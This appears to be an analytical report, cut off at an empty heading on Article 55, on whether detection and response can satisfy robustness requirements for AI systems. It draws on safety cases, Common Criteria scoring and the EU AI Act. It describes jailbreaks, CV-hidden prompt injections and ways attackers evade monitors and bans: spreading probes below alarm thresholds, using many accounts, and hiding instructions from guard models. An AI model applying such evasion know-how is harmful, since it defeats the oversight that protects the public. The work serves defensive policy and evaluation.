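# Whether detection and response can count toward robustness requirements for AI systems

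## What a robustness requirement asks for

Robustness is an AI system's capacity to keep working properly when its inputs or surroundings change, including when someone changes them to make it fail. Researchers showed in 2013 that very small changes to an image's pixels, often too slight for a person to notice, can change an image classifier's answer. Language models have related weaknesses. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its safeguards should block. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or a CV, that the model follows as though the user had given it.

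A robustness requirement is a rule that an AI system must withstand some attacker. Such rules appear in laws, technical standards and AI companies' own safety policies. The obvious way to comply is to make every attack fail. The alternative is to accept that some attacks will get through, and to detect them, stop them early, limit what attackers can obtain and fix the vulnerability afterwards. Engineers and policy researchers disagree about whether the alternative should count as compliance, partly because they use the word "robustness" to mean different things.

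### Four kinds of control

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes in some detail a hypothetical chat assistant that a company runs on its own servers and offers to the public through accounts.

Prevention stops an attack from succeeding when someone tries it. The developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests. A separate model, the input classifier, reads each request and rejects harmful ones before the assistant sees them, and an output classifier reads the answer before the user does. Detection means noticing that an attack is under way or has succeeded. The classifiers log each incident, and the developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets. Response is whatever the developer does next, which here means suspending accounts that keep making suspicious requests, banning them if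 they persist after a warning, reporting the worst cases to the authorities, and retraining the assistant and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours.

That list barely includes containment, meaning the limits a developer sets in advance on what a successful attack can reach or take. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives an example. The developer removes biology data from the main model's training and offers a biology-capable model only through a separate service, to customers who have shown a passport or similar identification. Someone who jailbreaks the main assistant then gets access only to a model that knows very little virology.

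The output classifier falls between two of these. The attacker has fooled the assistant into writing a harmful answer, but the classifier recognised it and nobody received it. This counts as prevention because the attack failed when it was tried, even though the classifier is a detector. If the review happens after the answer has gone out, it can detect the attack but not prevent it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) study jailbreak repair in this second case in *Rapid Response*. They assume that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer only once the user has it, perhaps because answers stream out word by word, or because careful review is too expensive or too slow.

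### The four parts of a requirement

A system can pass or fail a requirement that it "must withstand attacks" only after someone specifies four things: the loss event, which is the specific harm the rule is meant to prevent; the attacker model, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, resources and number of attempts; the level the system must reach; and the evidence that it reaches that level.

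Clymer and colleagues specify the loss event, the attacker, the level and the evidence. The loss event is large-scale harm of a named class, caused through a named pathway. The attacker is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The level is a threshold of expected harm, measured in deaths, money or another unit the developer chooses. For evidence, the developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards with a representative set of harmful requests, and plots the requests answered against the hours spent. The developer then uses another model to estimate how many real novices would put in those hours. The result is a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below the threshold.

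Of the four blanks, the loss event most affects whether detection can help. If the rule is that the assistant must never produce a harmful paragraph, the first such paragraph is the loss, and banning the user afterward is too late. If the loss is a finished weapon that would take an amateur weeks of advice to build, banning the user on the third day may prevent it.

The choice of loss event also changes how strong the same model looks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful categories. He attributed the difference to companies focusing their investment on a subset of misuse requests. Calling the model "robust" would be roughly right for that biological category but badly wrong for the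 others.

Even an attacker model less formal than those in the research literature limits what a test result means. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures robustness as the price an attacker would pay to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This price varied more than a hundredfold across four leading models. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works for most harmful requests in a domain) below an estimated $14,000. That result is useful for judging the risk from an attacker with $5,000, but much less so for one with $50,000.

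The hardest part of crediting bans and other responses is getting evidence of their effect, because a test that really banned its red team would mostly measure how fast the testers could open new accounts. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the test in two. In the main evaluation, the developer tells testers when they would have been banned, but leaves their accounts open and adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks again, which determines how much time to add. Bans and refusals are then both measured in hours of attacker effort. There is therefore no technical obstacle to counting a response if someone has measured it.

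### Three meanings of "robustness"

In much of machine learning, robustness is a property of a model. A model is robust at an input *x* if it returns the correct output *y* for every member of *A*(*x*), the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may submit. If it fails on even one version, it is not robust at *x*, no matter how rare that version is, how long an attacker would take to find it, or whether the operator logs the attempt and bans the attacker.

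Security teams more often use "robustness" to mean how much loss occurs when people attack a deployed system. They judge the whole system, including the classifiers, the account rules and the staff who read the logs.

The same product can have very different robustness figures depending on whether the model is tested alone or with its safeguards. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, prompt injections had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model-level figure also depends on where the model is working. In a constrained coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards.

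The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures in which attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. But in a browser test without safeguards, reported in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 with extended thinking and 3.70% of the time against Opus 5.

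The legal meaning of robustness may not match either technical use. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, show that for high-risk systems the Act covers deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" only for unintended errors and faults. Adversarial robustness therefore falls under the Act's cybersecurity paragraph rather than its robustness paragraph. Nolte et al. also point out that the Act mostly regulates whole systems, while researchers mostly test models.

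### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistant's safeguards stop 98% of attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. With 100 attempts, that is about 87%. If the company excludes the attacker after five attempts, it is about 10%.

Nothing about the model has changed between those two figures. The whole improvement comes from noticing and excluding, and it rests on four assumptions.

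The company has to notice failed attempts. If it excludes people after noticing five failures, but notices only half of all failures, the attacker gets about ten tries and the chance of success rises to about 18%.

Exclusion works only if the attacker cannot return. An attacker who opens twenty accounts and makes five attempts with each still has 100 attempts, and so an 87% chance of at least one success. Twenty separate attackers with five attempts each have the same combined chance, which matters if the requirement concerns whether anybody succeeds. For prompt injection, it may not be clear whom to exclude, since the person who planted text on a web page has no account with the company.

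The example also assumes that one success is enough. That is true of stealing a password file, but a project that needs long help from the model gives the defender many chances to catch the attacker. Redwood Research works through a case in which a would-be bioterrorist needs 100 answers and the monitoring has only a 5% chance of catching each dangerous query. The chance of catching the person before they get the hundredth answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If they needed only five answers, the same monitor would catch them about 23% of the time. Redwood Research thinks the many-answer case is more likely for biological weapons but concedes that this might be a crux.

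Published data most plainly contradict the assumption that attack attempts are independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate would give about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. A likely reason for the difference is that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. If attempts succeed 4% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average is 2% per attempt, but a hundred attempts succeed only about 49% of the time. Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than independence would predict, when an attacker learns from each failure what to change. A single-attempt figure therefore cannot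 replace a measurement at the number of attempts the attacker will really have.

### The two positions

A second assistant might have safeguards that let through only 0.1% of attempts but never exclude anyone. Over 100 attempts, it has a 9.5% chance of failing. The assistant above is twenty times more likely to fail on each attempt, but it excludes people quickly, so its chance of failing is 9.6%. Should a requirement treat the two as equally robust?

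Opponents of counting detection point out that the first assistant's figure depends on the exclusion. If the exclusion stops working, that figure rises from 10% to 87%, while the second assistant's stays the same. Credit for detection lets a weak system pass because of a control that attackers will target next, and that control is often another language model with its own weaknesses. Willison (2022), in *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*, objected on these lines to classifiers as a solution to prompt injection. *Beyond guardrails*, by engineers at the software company Red Hat, adds that an attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the main model can decode but a small guard model cannot. A guard as capable as the main model would make every prompt slower and more expensive to process. The paper regards such filters as a safety net at best.

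Willison (2025), a software developer, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. Parameterised queries keep user input separate from the commands. They stop the attack completely when programmers apply them correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake can fix it and restore full protection. Willison argues that if this fix had worked only 99% of the time, nothing that relies on a relational database would be safe. In a later post he calls 99% "a failing grade", because an adversary will look for the other 1%. He rejects controls that probably work as substitutes for one that certainly does, but he does not insist that the model itself resist every attack. He usually recommends containment, by removing the routes through which an AI agent could send out stolen data.

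The opposing position rests on evidence that AI systems' defences keep being broken. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that the institute's testers have found vulnerabilities in every system they examined, although the effort needed has grown for some categories of request, by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Peng and colleagues note that outsiders publicly broke even one of the stronger recent defences within hours of its release, and they propose fast repair because nobody has achieved complete resistance. If a rule demands prevention alone and no deployed model can provide it, either companies will withdraw their products or, more plausibly, everyone will come to ignore the rule.

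The best recent results weaken this point but do not refute it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Attackers do not choose their attacks at random, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes in 129 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

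Another reason to doubt that the SQL remedy will carry over is structural. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database treats commands and data as different things, whereas a language model has only text from which it predicts the next token. Developers can mark some of that text as data, but the model has no built-in boundary to enforce. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that builders should reduce its likelihood and impact and monitor for failed attempts. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

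That last suggestion answers the complaint that a prevention-only rule would be impossible to meet, since a company can always leave the capability out. For some losses, this may be the right result. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* comes close to this view. It prefers measures that mitigate harm or respond to it, because they interfere less with legitimate use, but it finds them insufficient in some cases and holds that the prospect of severe harm can justify even fairly blunt limits on what a model will do. Redwood Research argues for monitoring and bans, but excludes models whose weights anyone can download from its argument, because their developers cannot monitor queries or close accounts.

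## How the attacker is specified

Redwood Research leaves downloadable models out of its argument because someone attacking one needs no account and nobody is watching. Detection helps a defender only if the attacker needs something the defender can take away after noticing the attack: time with the system, repeated attempts, an account, or secrecy. Secrecy matters most when the owner can undo the loss. An owner who discovers that a password was stolen can change it, but can't take back stolen model weights. If the attacker model specifies an attacker who needs none of these four things, it rules out credit for any detector.

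### The fixed-distance attacker

Much of the academic work on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has designed to make a model err, does exactly this. The attacker starts from an ordinary input *x* whose correct label is *y*, and may submit any altered input *x̂* within a distance ε of it. For images the distance is often the largest change to any pixel, and a common limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes the robust risk of a classifier *f* as

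R(*f*) = E[ max 1{*f*(*x̂*) ≠ *y*} ],

where the maximum runs over every *x̂* with d(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ ε. The term 1{…} equals 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. The maximum expresses the rule that one bad version is enough. E then averages over ordinary inputs, so the result is the share of inputs that some allowed alteration can turn into an error.

Researchers usually also assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. The attacker can then compute gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error, and use a private copy of the model to search for an input that fools it. The defender sees none of the failed attempts, so the first input to reach the defender's system is one that works.

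This calculation cannot account for later response because the formula has no terms for time, the number of attempts, the attacker's identity or any harm beyond the error itself.

One narrow kind of detection does fit. Tramèr gives a second definition of robustness, for models that may reject an input instead of labelling it. Such a model is robust at *x* if it labels *x* correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every *x̂* in range. Without the condition on *x*, a model that rejected everything would count as robust. But the rejection has to come before the system acts, which makes it prevention in the sense used here. Tramèr also proves that robustness with rejection is nearly as hard to achieve as robustness through correct labelling alone.

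Robust risk is only partly a worst-case measure. It takes the worst alteration of each input but averages over inputs, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. If a system has a robust risk of 5%, one starting input in twenty is vulnerable, and an attacker who can choose the starting input will choose one of those.

### Whether anyone attacks this way

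Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that defended models under roughly these rules. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes too small to see, and could not find a compelling example. For example, an attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, since viewers want the stream and will tolerate a worse picture.

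One proposal is to describe attackers by what they must preserve. Someone pirating a broadcast of a fight has to keep the video watchable. A malware author has to disguise the program without breaking it. A person trying to evade face-recognition cameras has to avoid looking odd to the guards. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has nothing to preserve and can show its camera anything.

A model can withstand mathematically sophisticated attacks and still fail against crude ones, as Gilmer and colleagues showed in a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The best defence of the time had withstood many attacks that kept the altered image within a fixed distance of the original. Gilmer and colleagues instead changed only background pixels, by as much as they liked, and left the digit legible. The defence resisted none of these attacks. Drawing a randomly angled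 line across the image also worked, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the model.

For detection, though, the more useful part of their argument concerns who moves first. Under the standard rules, the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. If the attacker instead has to commit first, to a method that does not depend on the defender's model, that method will produce a recognisable family of inputs, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. Spam filtering repeats this cycle. Its operators can learn from spam that got through because one delivered advertisement does little damage, but this approach would be unacceptable if the first message to get through caused a disaster.

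In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked at what attackers do in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the model was unsure about some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to sort. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. A small sample of the rest used decades-old evasion tricks.

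They also describe Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by querying it repeatedly. A spammer has to get past every layer, the final decision is not instantaneous, and the spammer gets little feedback about which layer stopped them. An attacker model that covers only the neural network at the bottom of the stack omits most of the defence.

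This evidence is weaker than the title suggests. A database of reported incidents will tend to miss attacks meant to go unreported. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector could not classify confidently, so a page that fooled it completely would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues concede on one of their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim.

Later papers have extended the argument without settling it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and finds that some would not have served any plausible attacker's goal, while others were carried out by academics and it was unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same claim about systems that detect intrusions into computer networks, arguing in part that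 outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients or easily query it. That reasoning does not apply to a chat assistant, which anyone with an account can query.

An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps whichever version does best, and repeats. Working without gradients takes more guesses. Each guess on the live system is a chance to get caught, but the defender learns nothing from guesses made on a copy.

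The best argument for the worst-case model is that defenders who assumed a more convenient attacker have often overestimated their defences. Gilmer and colleagues, despite their criticism of the model, count 18 proposed defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than claimed. Tramèr re-examined 14 published detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them would imply classifiers far more robust than any known. Other researchers later broke many of the 14 completely. A common mistake is to test a detector only against attacks that were not designed to evade it. A worst-case model prevents defenders from choosing an attacker they can beat, though it doesn't predict who will actually attack.

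Apruzzese and colleagues answer that defences which work only against poorly informed attackers still have value, since most real attackers are poorly informed. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the Gilmer paper who dissents from part of it, cites a comparison in which a model hardened against fixed-distance attacks makes more mistakes on ordinary images than an undefended one. He concludes that choosing the hardened model makes sense only for someone who expects such attackers to be present at least 7.1% of the time. This reasoning works well for choosing between two image classifiers but less well for weapons guidance, where attackers might account for a tiny fraction of traffic and nearly all of the harm.

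### Points for effort

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, uses a more graduated method. Under the evaluation manual of Common Criteria (2022), evaluators score the effort an attack requires on five factors, add up the points to get its "attack potential", and compare the total with the strength of attacker the product is meant to resist.

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. It scores 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks and 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months. Expertise scores 0 for a layman, 3 for someone proficient, 6 for an expert and 8 if the attack needs experts in several fields. Knowledge of the target scores 0 if the attacker needs only public information and 11 if they need something only a few of the developer's staff know. Equipment scores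 0 if anyone can get it easily, 4 if it is specialised, 7 if it has to be specially made and 9 if the attack needs several kinds of specially made equipment.

The fifth factor, window of opportunity, is the one that accounts for detection. An attack scores 0 if it needs no access to the product or if access carries no risk of detection. It scores 1 if it needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies of the product, 4 if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies, and 10 if it needs more.

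In an invented attack on the hosted assistant from the previous section, an expert with a laptop and public information probes the assistant through an ordinary account for three weeks until she finds a universal jailbreak. The table shows how this attack scores with no detector, with a detector that could catch her at any time during the three weeks, and with the same detector if she has to spread her probing over ten weeks to stay below its alarm threshold.

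| Factor | No detector | Detector, three weeks | Detector, ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Attack potential | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | Beyond High |
| Highest of five assurance levels still open to the product | 2 | 3 | 5 |

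The same detector adds either 4 or 16 points, depending on how the evaluator thinks the attacker will react to it. Where an attacker can trade one factor for another, the manual tells evaluators to use the lower-scoring combination. If the expert can buy thirty accounts and still finish in three weeks, 26 is the wrong score and 14 is closer. This treats an account like a copy of the product, which stretches the manual's wording. If accounts are free and nobody can trace them to her, detection poses no risk and the score returns to 10.

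The manual also has a rating of "none", which removes an attack from the list because there isn't enough opportunity to carry it out. Its example is a building where guards make regular rounds and an intruder would need two weeks undisturbed. Detection gets full credit in this case, but the manual explicitly rules out such credit for products that attackers can reach over a network and products whose physical surroundings are unknown. A hosted assistant is reachable over a network by design, so on this reading a monitoring team can make it harder to attack but cannot make an attack count as impossible.

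In the other example of "none", the owner changes a key every week and an attack on the key takes two weeks, so the attack fails whether or not anybody detects it.

A worked example about PINs shows how little protection a response may give. Users choose a PIN of at least four digits, without repeats or simple sequences, which leaves 5,026 possibilities in the worst case. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess. However, it resets its count after five minutes, a detail that an informed attacker would look for first. An attacker who makes five guesses every five minutes never triggers the lock and needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours. The evaluators give this attack 1 point, too low to rate. Without the reset, the attacker could make only about six guesses an hour and would need some 17 days at a single terminal.

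The manual states that its values have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting for different technologies, so these totals should not be read as measurements. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a draft document from the EU's cybersecurity agency, adjusts the values for smartcards based on evaluation experience. An evaluator would also have to apply the corrections in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). A version for language models would need rules for valuing an account and for scoring an attacker who buys a finished jailbreak.

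### Attackers in AI policy

The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from NIST, the US standards agency (AI 100-2), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are disruption, wrong outputs, loss of privacy and, for generative models, misuse. The taxonomy provides shared terms but doesn't define what a system must withstand to pass. For instance, it lists query access as a capability, but a rule that relied on account bans would still have to specify how many queries the attacker can make and through how many accounts.

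*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers who might steal model weights into five categories of operational capacity: amateurs, professionals looking for easy opportunities, criminal syndicates and insiders, routine operations by leading state-level institutions, and those institutions' top-priority operations. It defines five corresponding security levels. A company at level 3 should be able to thwart the syndicates and insiders but perhaps not a state. Detection is less useful against states, because a state agency that gets caught can expect a diplomatic complaint and can try again by another route, while an amateur may go to prison.

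Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) specifies which attackers on such a ladder the company aimed to defend against. The document applied version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The ASL-3 Security Standard called for model weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Those attackers included hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic left out state programmes that target the company specifically, and around ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on unknown software flaws. It excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm such groups could already do.

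Anthropic covered "basic" insiders, employees with no access to the systems that process the weights, but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request it for a limited time. The distinction matters for detection because an employee with legitimate access looks normal in the logs for most of a theft. Unusual behaviour may show only when the employee starts transferring the weights out, which is one reason the company was introducing limits on outbound data.

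For misuse, Anthropic considered a different attacker, a person or group with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its consultations with experts suggested that most of the danger lay in long processes that need repeated interactions. It therefore did not aim to block single, commonly available facts such as the formula for sarin.

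Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around a weaker opponent still, a novice or "lone wolf" with under $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Two parts of the argument depend heavily on that definition. First, the developer has to show that the assistant can cause the harm in question only by helping novices along the chosen pathway, so the case fails if an expert would benefit from the assistant, however well the bans work. Second, the red team has to be more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, with comparable resources and good incentives. Underpaid testers would give up sooner, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are.

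### One assistant, three attackers

Suppose that staff review each day's conversations with the assistant overnight and close offending accounts the next morning. As in Redwood Research's example, the review has a 5% chance of catching any one dangerous answer, and a weapons project needs 100 answers. Suppose also that the attacker already has a jailbreak that gets past the real-time safeguards, so only the review can stop them.

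When the research rules are adapted to language, the attacker may reword a request in any way, knows everything about the model, and wins by getting one harmful answer. The overnight review doesn't help the defender under these rules, because it starts after the attacker has won.

Suppose instead that a novice has one account, tied to a passport, and asks ten dangerous questions a day. To get the hundredth answer, the novice has to escape nine nightly reviews covering 90 answers. The chance of that is 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. If the novice can't open another account, the review should get most of the credit for preventing the loss, even though it misses 19 out of 20 dangerous answers.

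A better-funded group has a hundred accounts in different names and asks one question through each. The review catches about five of the accounts. The group probably already has the answers to those five questions, because the bans come the next morning, and it can ask them again elsewhere if it needs to. Unless the developer can tell that the accounts belong together, the credit for detection and response falls almost to zero.

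The software and staff are the same in all three cases. A developer who claims the 99% is also implicitly claiming that the attacker is one person with one account, and would need evidence for that claim just as they would for the 5%.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

The novice's rate of ten questions a day was also an assumption. At 50 a day, only one review happens before the hundredth answer, and the chance of success rises from 1% to about 8%. If an AI agent asks all 100 questions in an afternoon, before any review, the chance is 100%. A later review may still lead to an arrest, but it comes too late to prevent the loss.

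Common Criteria points fall similarly. Suppose an agent does the expert's three weeks of probing in a few hours, for an owner with no special skill. Elapsed time drops from 4 to 0 and expertise from 6 to 0. Window of opportunity drops from 4 to 1, because the attack now needs less than a day of access. The total goes from 14 to 1, the same as the PIN. The manual already allows for part of this, noting that freely distributed attack tools can remove the need for expertise.

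A faster attacker weakens any control that waits for a person to act. An automatic rule that closes an account after five suspicious requests works equally well whether those requests take a week or a second. But an agent may be able to run many accounts at once, which weakens even this rule unless opening an account requires something hard to duplicate, such as a verified identity.

AI agents will speed up some attacks less than others. A person trying to grow a pathogen has to wait for the culture, and may not know what to ask next until an experiment has failed. An agent can write the questions faster but can't shorten the wait. Cyberattacks have much less of this built-in delay, so a response time that is adequate against biological misuse could be far too slow against a cyberattack.

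Attacker models that measure effort in human hours therefore need another unit. Clymer and colleagues' novice could spend the $30,000 on computing and make far more attempts in two weeks than a person typing alone. They already argue that a red team should have at least the resources the novice is expected to have, which now means giving it AI agents. The developer could then report the attacker's limits as attempts, accounts and money, along with the response time, so that readers can see how many attempts an attacker could make before the developer responds.

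## What laws, standards and certification schemes accept

Legal texts on AI security seldom state how many attempts, accounts or hours companies should assume an attacker has. Most list the kinds of measures a company must take and let the company decide how much of each is enough. Whether detection and response can count therefore depends heavily on the wording of those lists.

Two articles of the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, are relevant. Article 15 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Article 55's security rules would usually apply to the model behind a public chat assistant like the one in the earlier examples. Article 15 would apply only if somebody adapted the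 assistant to a high-risk use, such as ranking job applicants.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems. Companies must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Robustness may come from technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a system can comply even if part of it fails, as long as something safe takes over.

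Article 15(5) requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. For weaknesses specific to AI, the technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The list covers poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws", a term the Act does not define.

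The European Commission's *Article 15* page has a short summary above the legal text. The summary mentions only measures "to prevent cyber-attacks" and omits the other four verbs in the legal text, which are "detect", "respond to", "resolve" and "control for". The Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

Nolte and colleagues read the Act's "robustness" requirement as covering accidents and its "cybersecurity" requirement as covering attacks. In their reading, the robustness requirement is stricter, because a system must be "as resilient as possible" against accidents but only "resilient" against attackers. They suggest the reason is that a provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has more control over its own faults than over other people's behaviour. They also conclude that the Act does not require complete resistance, because nobody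 can anticipate every attack, attackers adapt to defences, and Article 9 allows acceptable risk to remain. On this point the Act is much closer to the view that robustness means keeping losses low than to the worst-case view.

Many EU security laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both technical and organisational measures. Article 15(5) of the AI Act mentions only technical ones, and Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether organisational measures are implied. This matters for response because software that closes an account after five suspicious requests is plainly a technical solution, but an analyst who reads logs overnight and closes the account in the morning is harder to classify as one. Recital 76 refers more broadly to "suitable measures, such as security controls". Recitals are not binding, but EU courts give them considerable weight. Some of the staff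 work may also fall to the customer, because Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to take their own organisational measures.

### Whether all five kinds of measure are necessary

The strictest reading of Article 15(5) requires a provider to have all five kinds of measure for every kind of attack. The word "and" supports this reading. "Where appropriate" would then excuse a measure only if it had no purpose in that system. The *Article 15* guidance from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, leans toward this reading. Its yes-or-no evidence of compliance lists an alert system for unusual behaviour separately from robustness tests and security tests. The weakness of a yes-or-no item is that it records only whether an alarm exists, not how many attacks the alarm catches.

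The weakest reading treats the five measures as alternatives. A provider with an easily fooled model would prefer it, and could argue that "where appropriate" lets it choose, and that monitoring and repair are the appropriate measures for its product. The word "resilient" gives this some support, since engineers often use it for recovery as well as resistance. But the legislators wrote "and", not "or", and it is hard to call a system resilient just because it keeps a record when outsiders can alter it whenever they like.

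A third possibility is that detection may supplement prevention but never replace it. Article 15(5) lists "prevent" first but does not otherwise rank its five verbs. Article 9(5), on risk management, supports this reading better. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to apply mitigation and control measures to the risks they cannot eliminate. A provider would struggle to justify only logging an attack it could easily have blocked. But detection does not always come second under Article 9(5), because a classifier built into the product is part of its design.

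Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires a provider to assess each component separately and then combine the results to judge the whole system. On that view, a provider with good monitoring must still assess the model, but the monitoring can improve the overall result.

Taken together, the provisions best fit a default in which the provider considers all five kinds of measure for each attack, blocks what it feasibly can, and gives reasons for anything it leaves out. How far detection can then make up for imperfect prevention depends on the loss the attack could cause.

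The same words, "where appropriate", could reasonably allow much more reliance on detection for recruitment software than for an automatic border gate. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in white text in a CV, and the ranking software follows it. The attack has succeeded, but nobody has lost anything if the software flags the mismatch between the text it read and the text visible on the page, and a recruiter redoes the ranking before inviting anyone to interview. If an impostor fools the face-recognition system at the border gate, an alert ten minutes later may help the police, but it comes too late to stop the impostor from entering the country.

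### When the person exploiting the system is a permitted user

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that the Act's terms suit AI agents, systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision. They consider accuracy, consistency and robustness poor proxies for whether an agent does its job reliably. They think robustness comes closest but is difficult to achieve in practice. They also argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is doubtful for an agent that plans and adapts.

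Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Employees talked it into steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. An improved version did better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

An office shop is not a high-risk system, but the example shows a difficulty with Article 15. The people asking for discounts were allowed to use the machine, so they may not have been "unauthorised third parties". If their behaviour falls under Article 15(4), as a problem arising from interaction with people, the operator could point to a fail-safe plan such as a cap on losses. If it falls under Article 15(5), the operator has to consider measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks. A jailbreak by a paying customer raises the same question.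 Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks under cybersecurity, which seems the better answer because the customer has permission to use the system but not to defeat its safeguards.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

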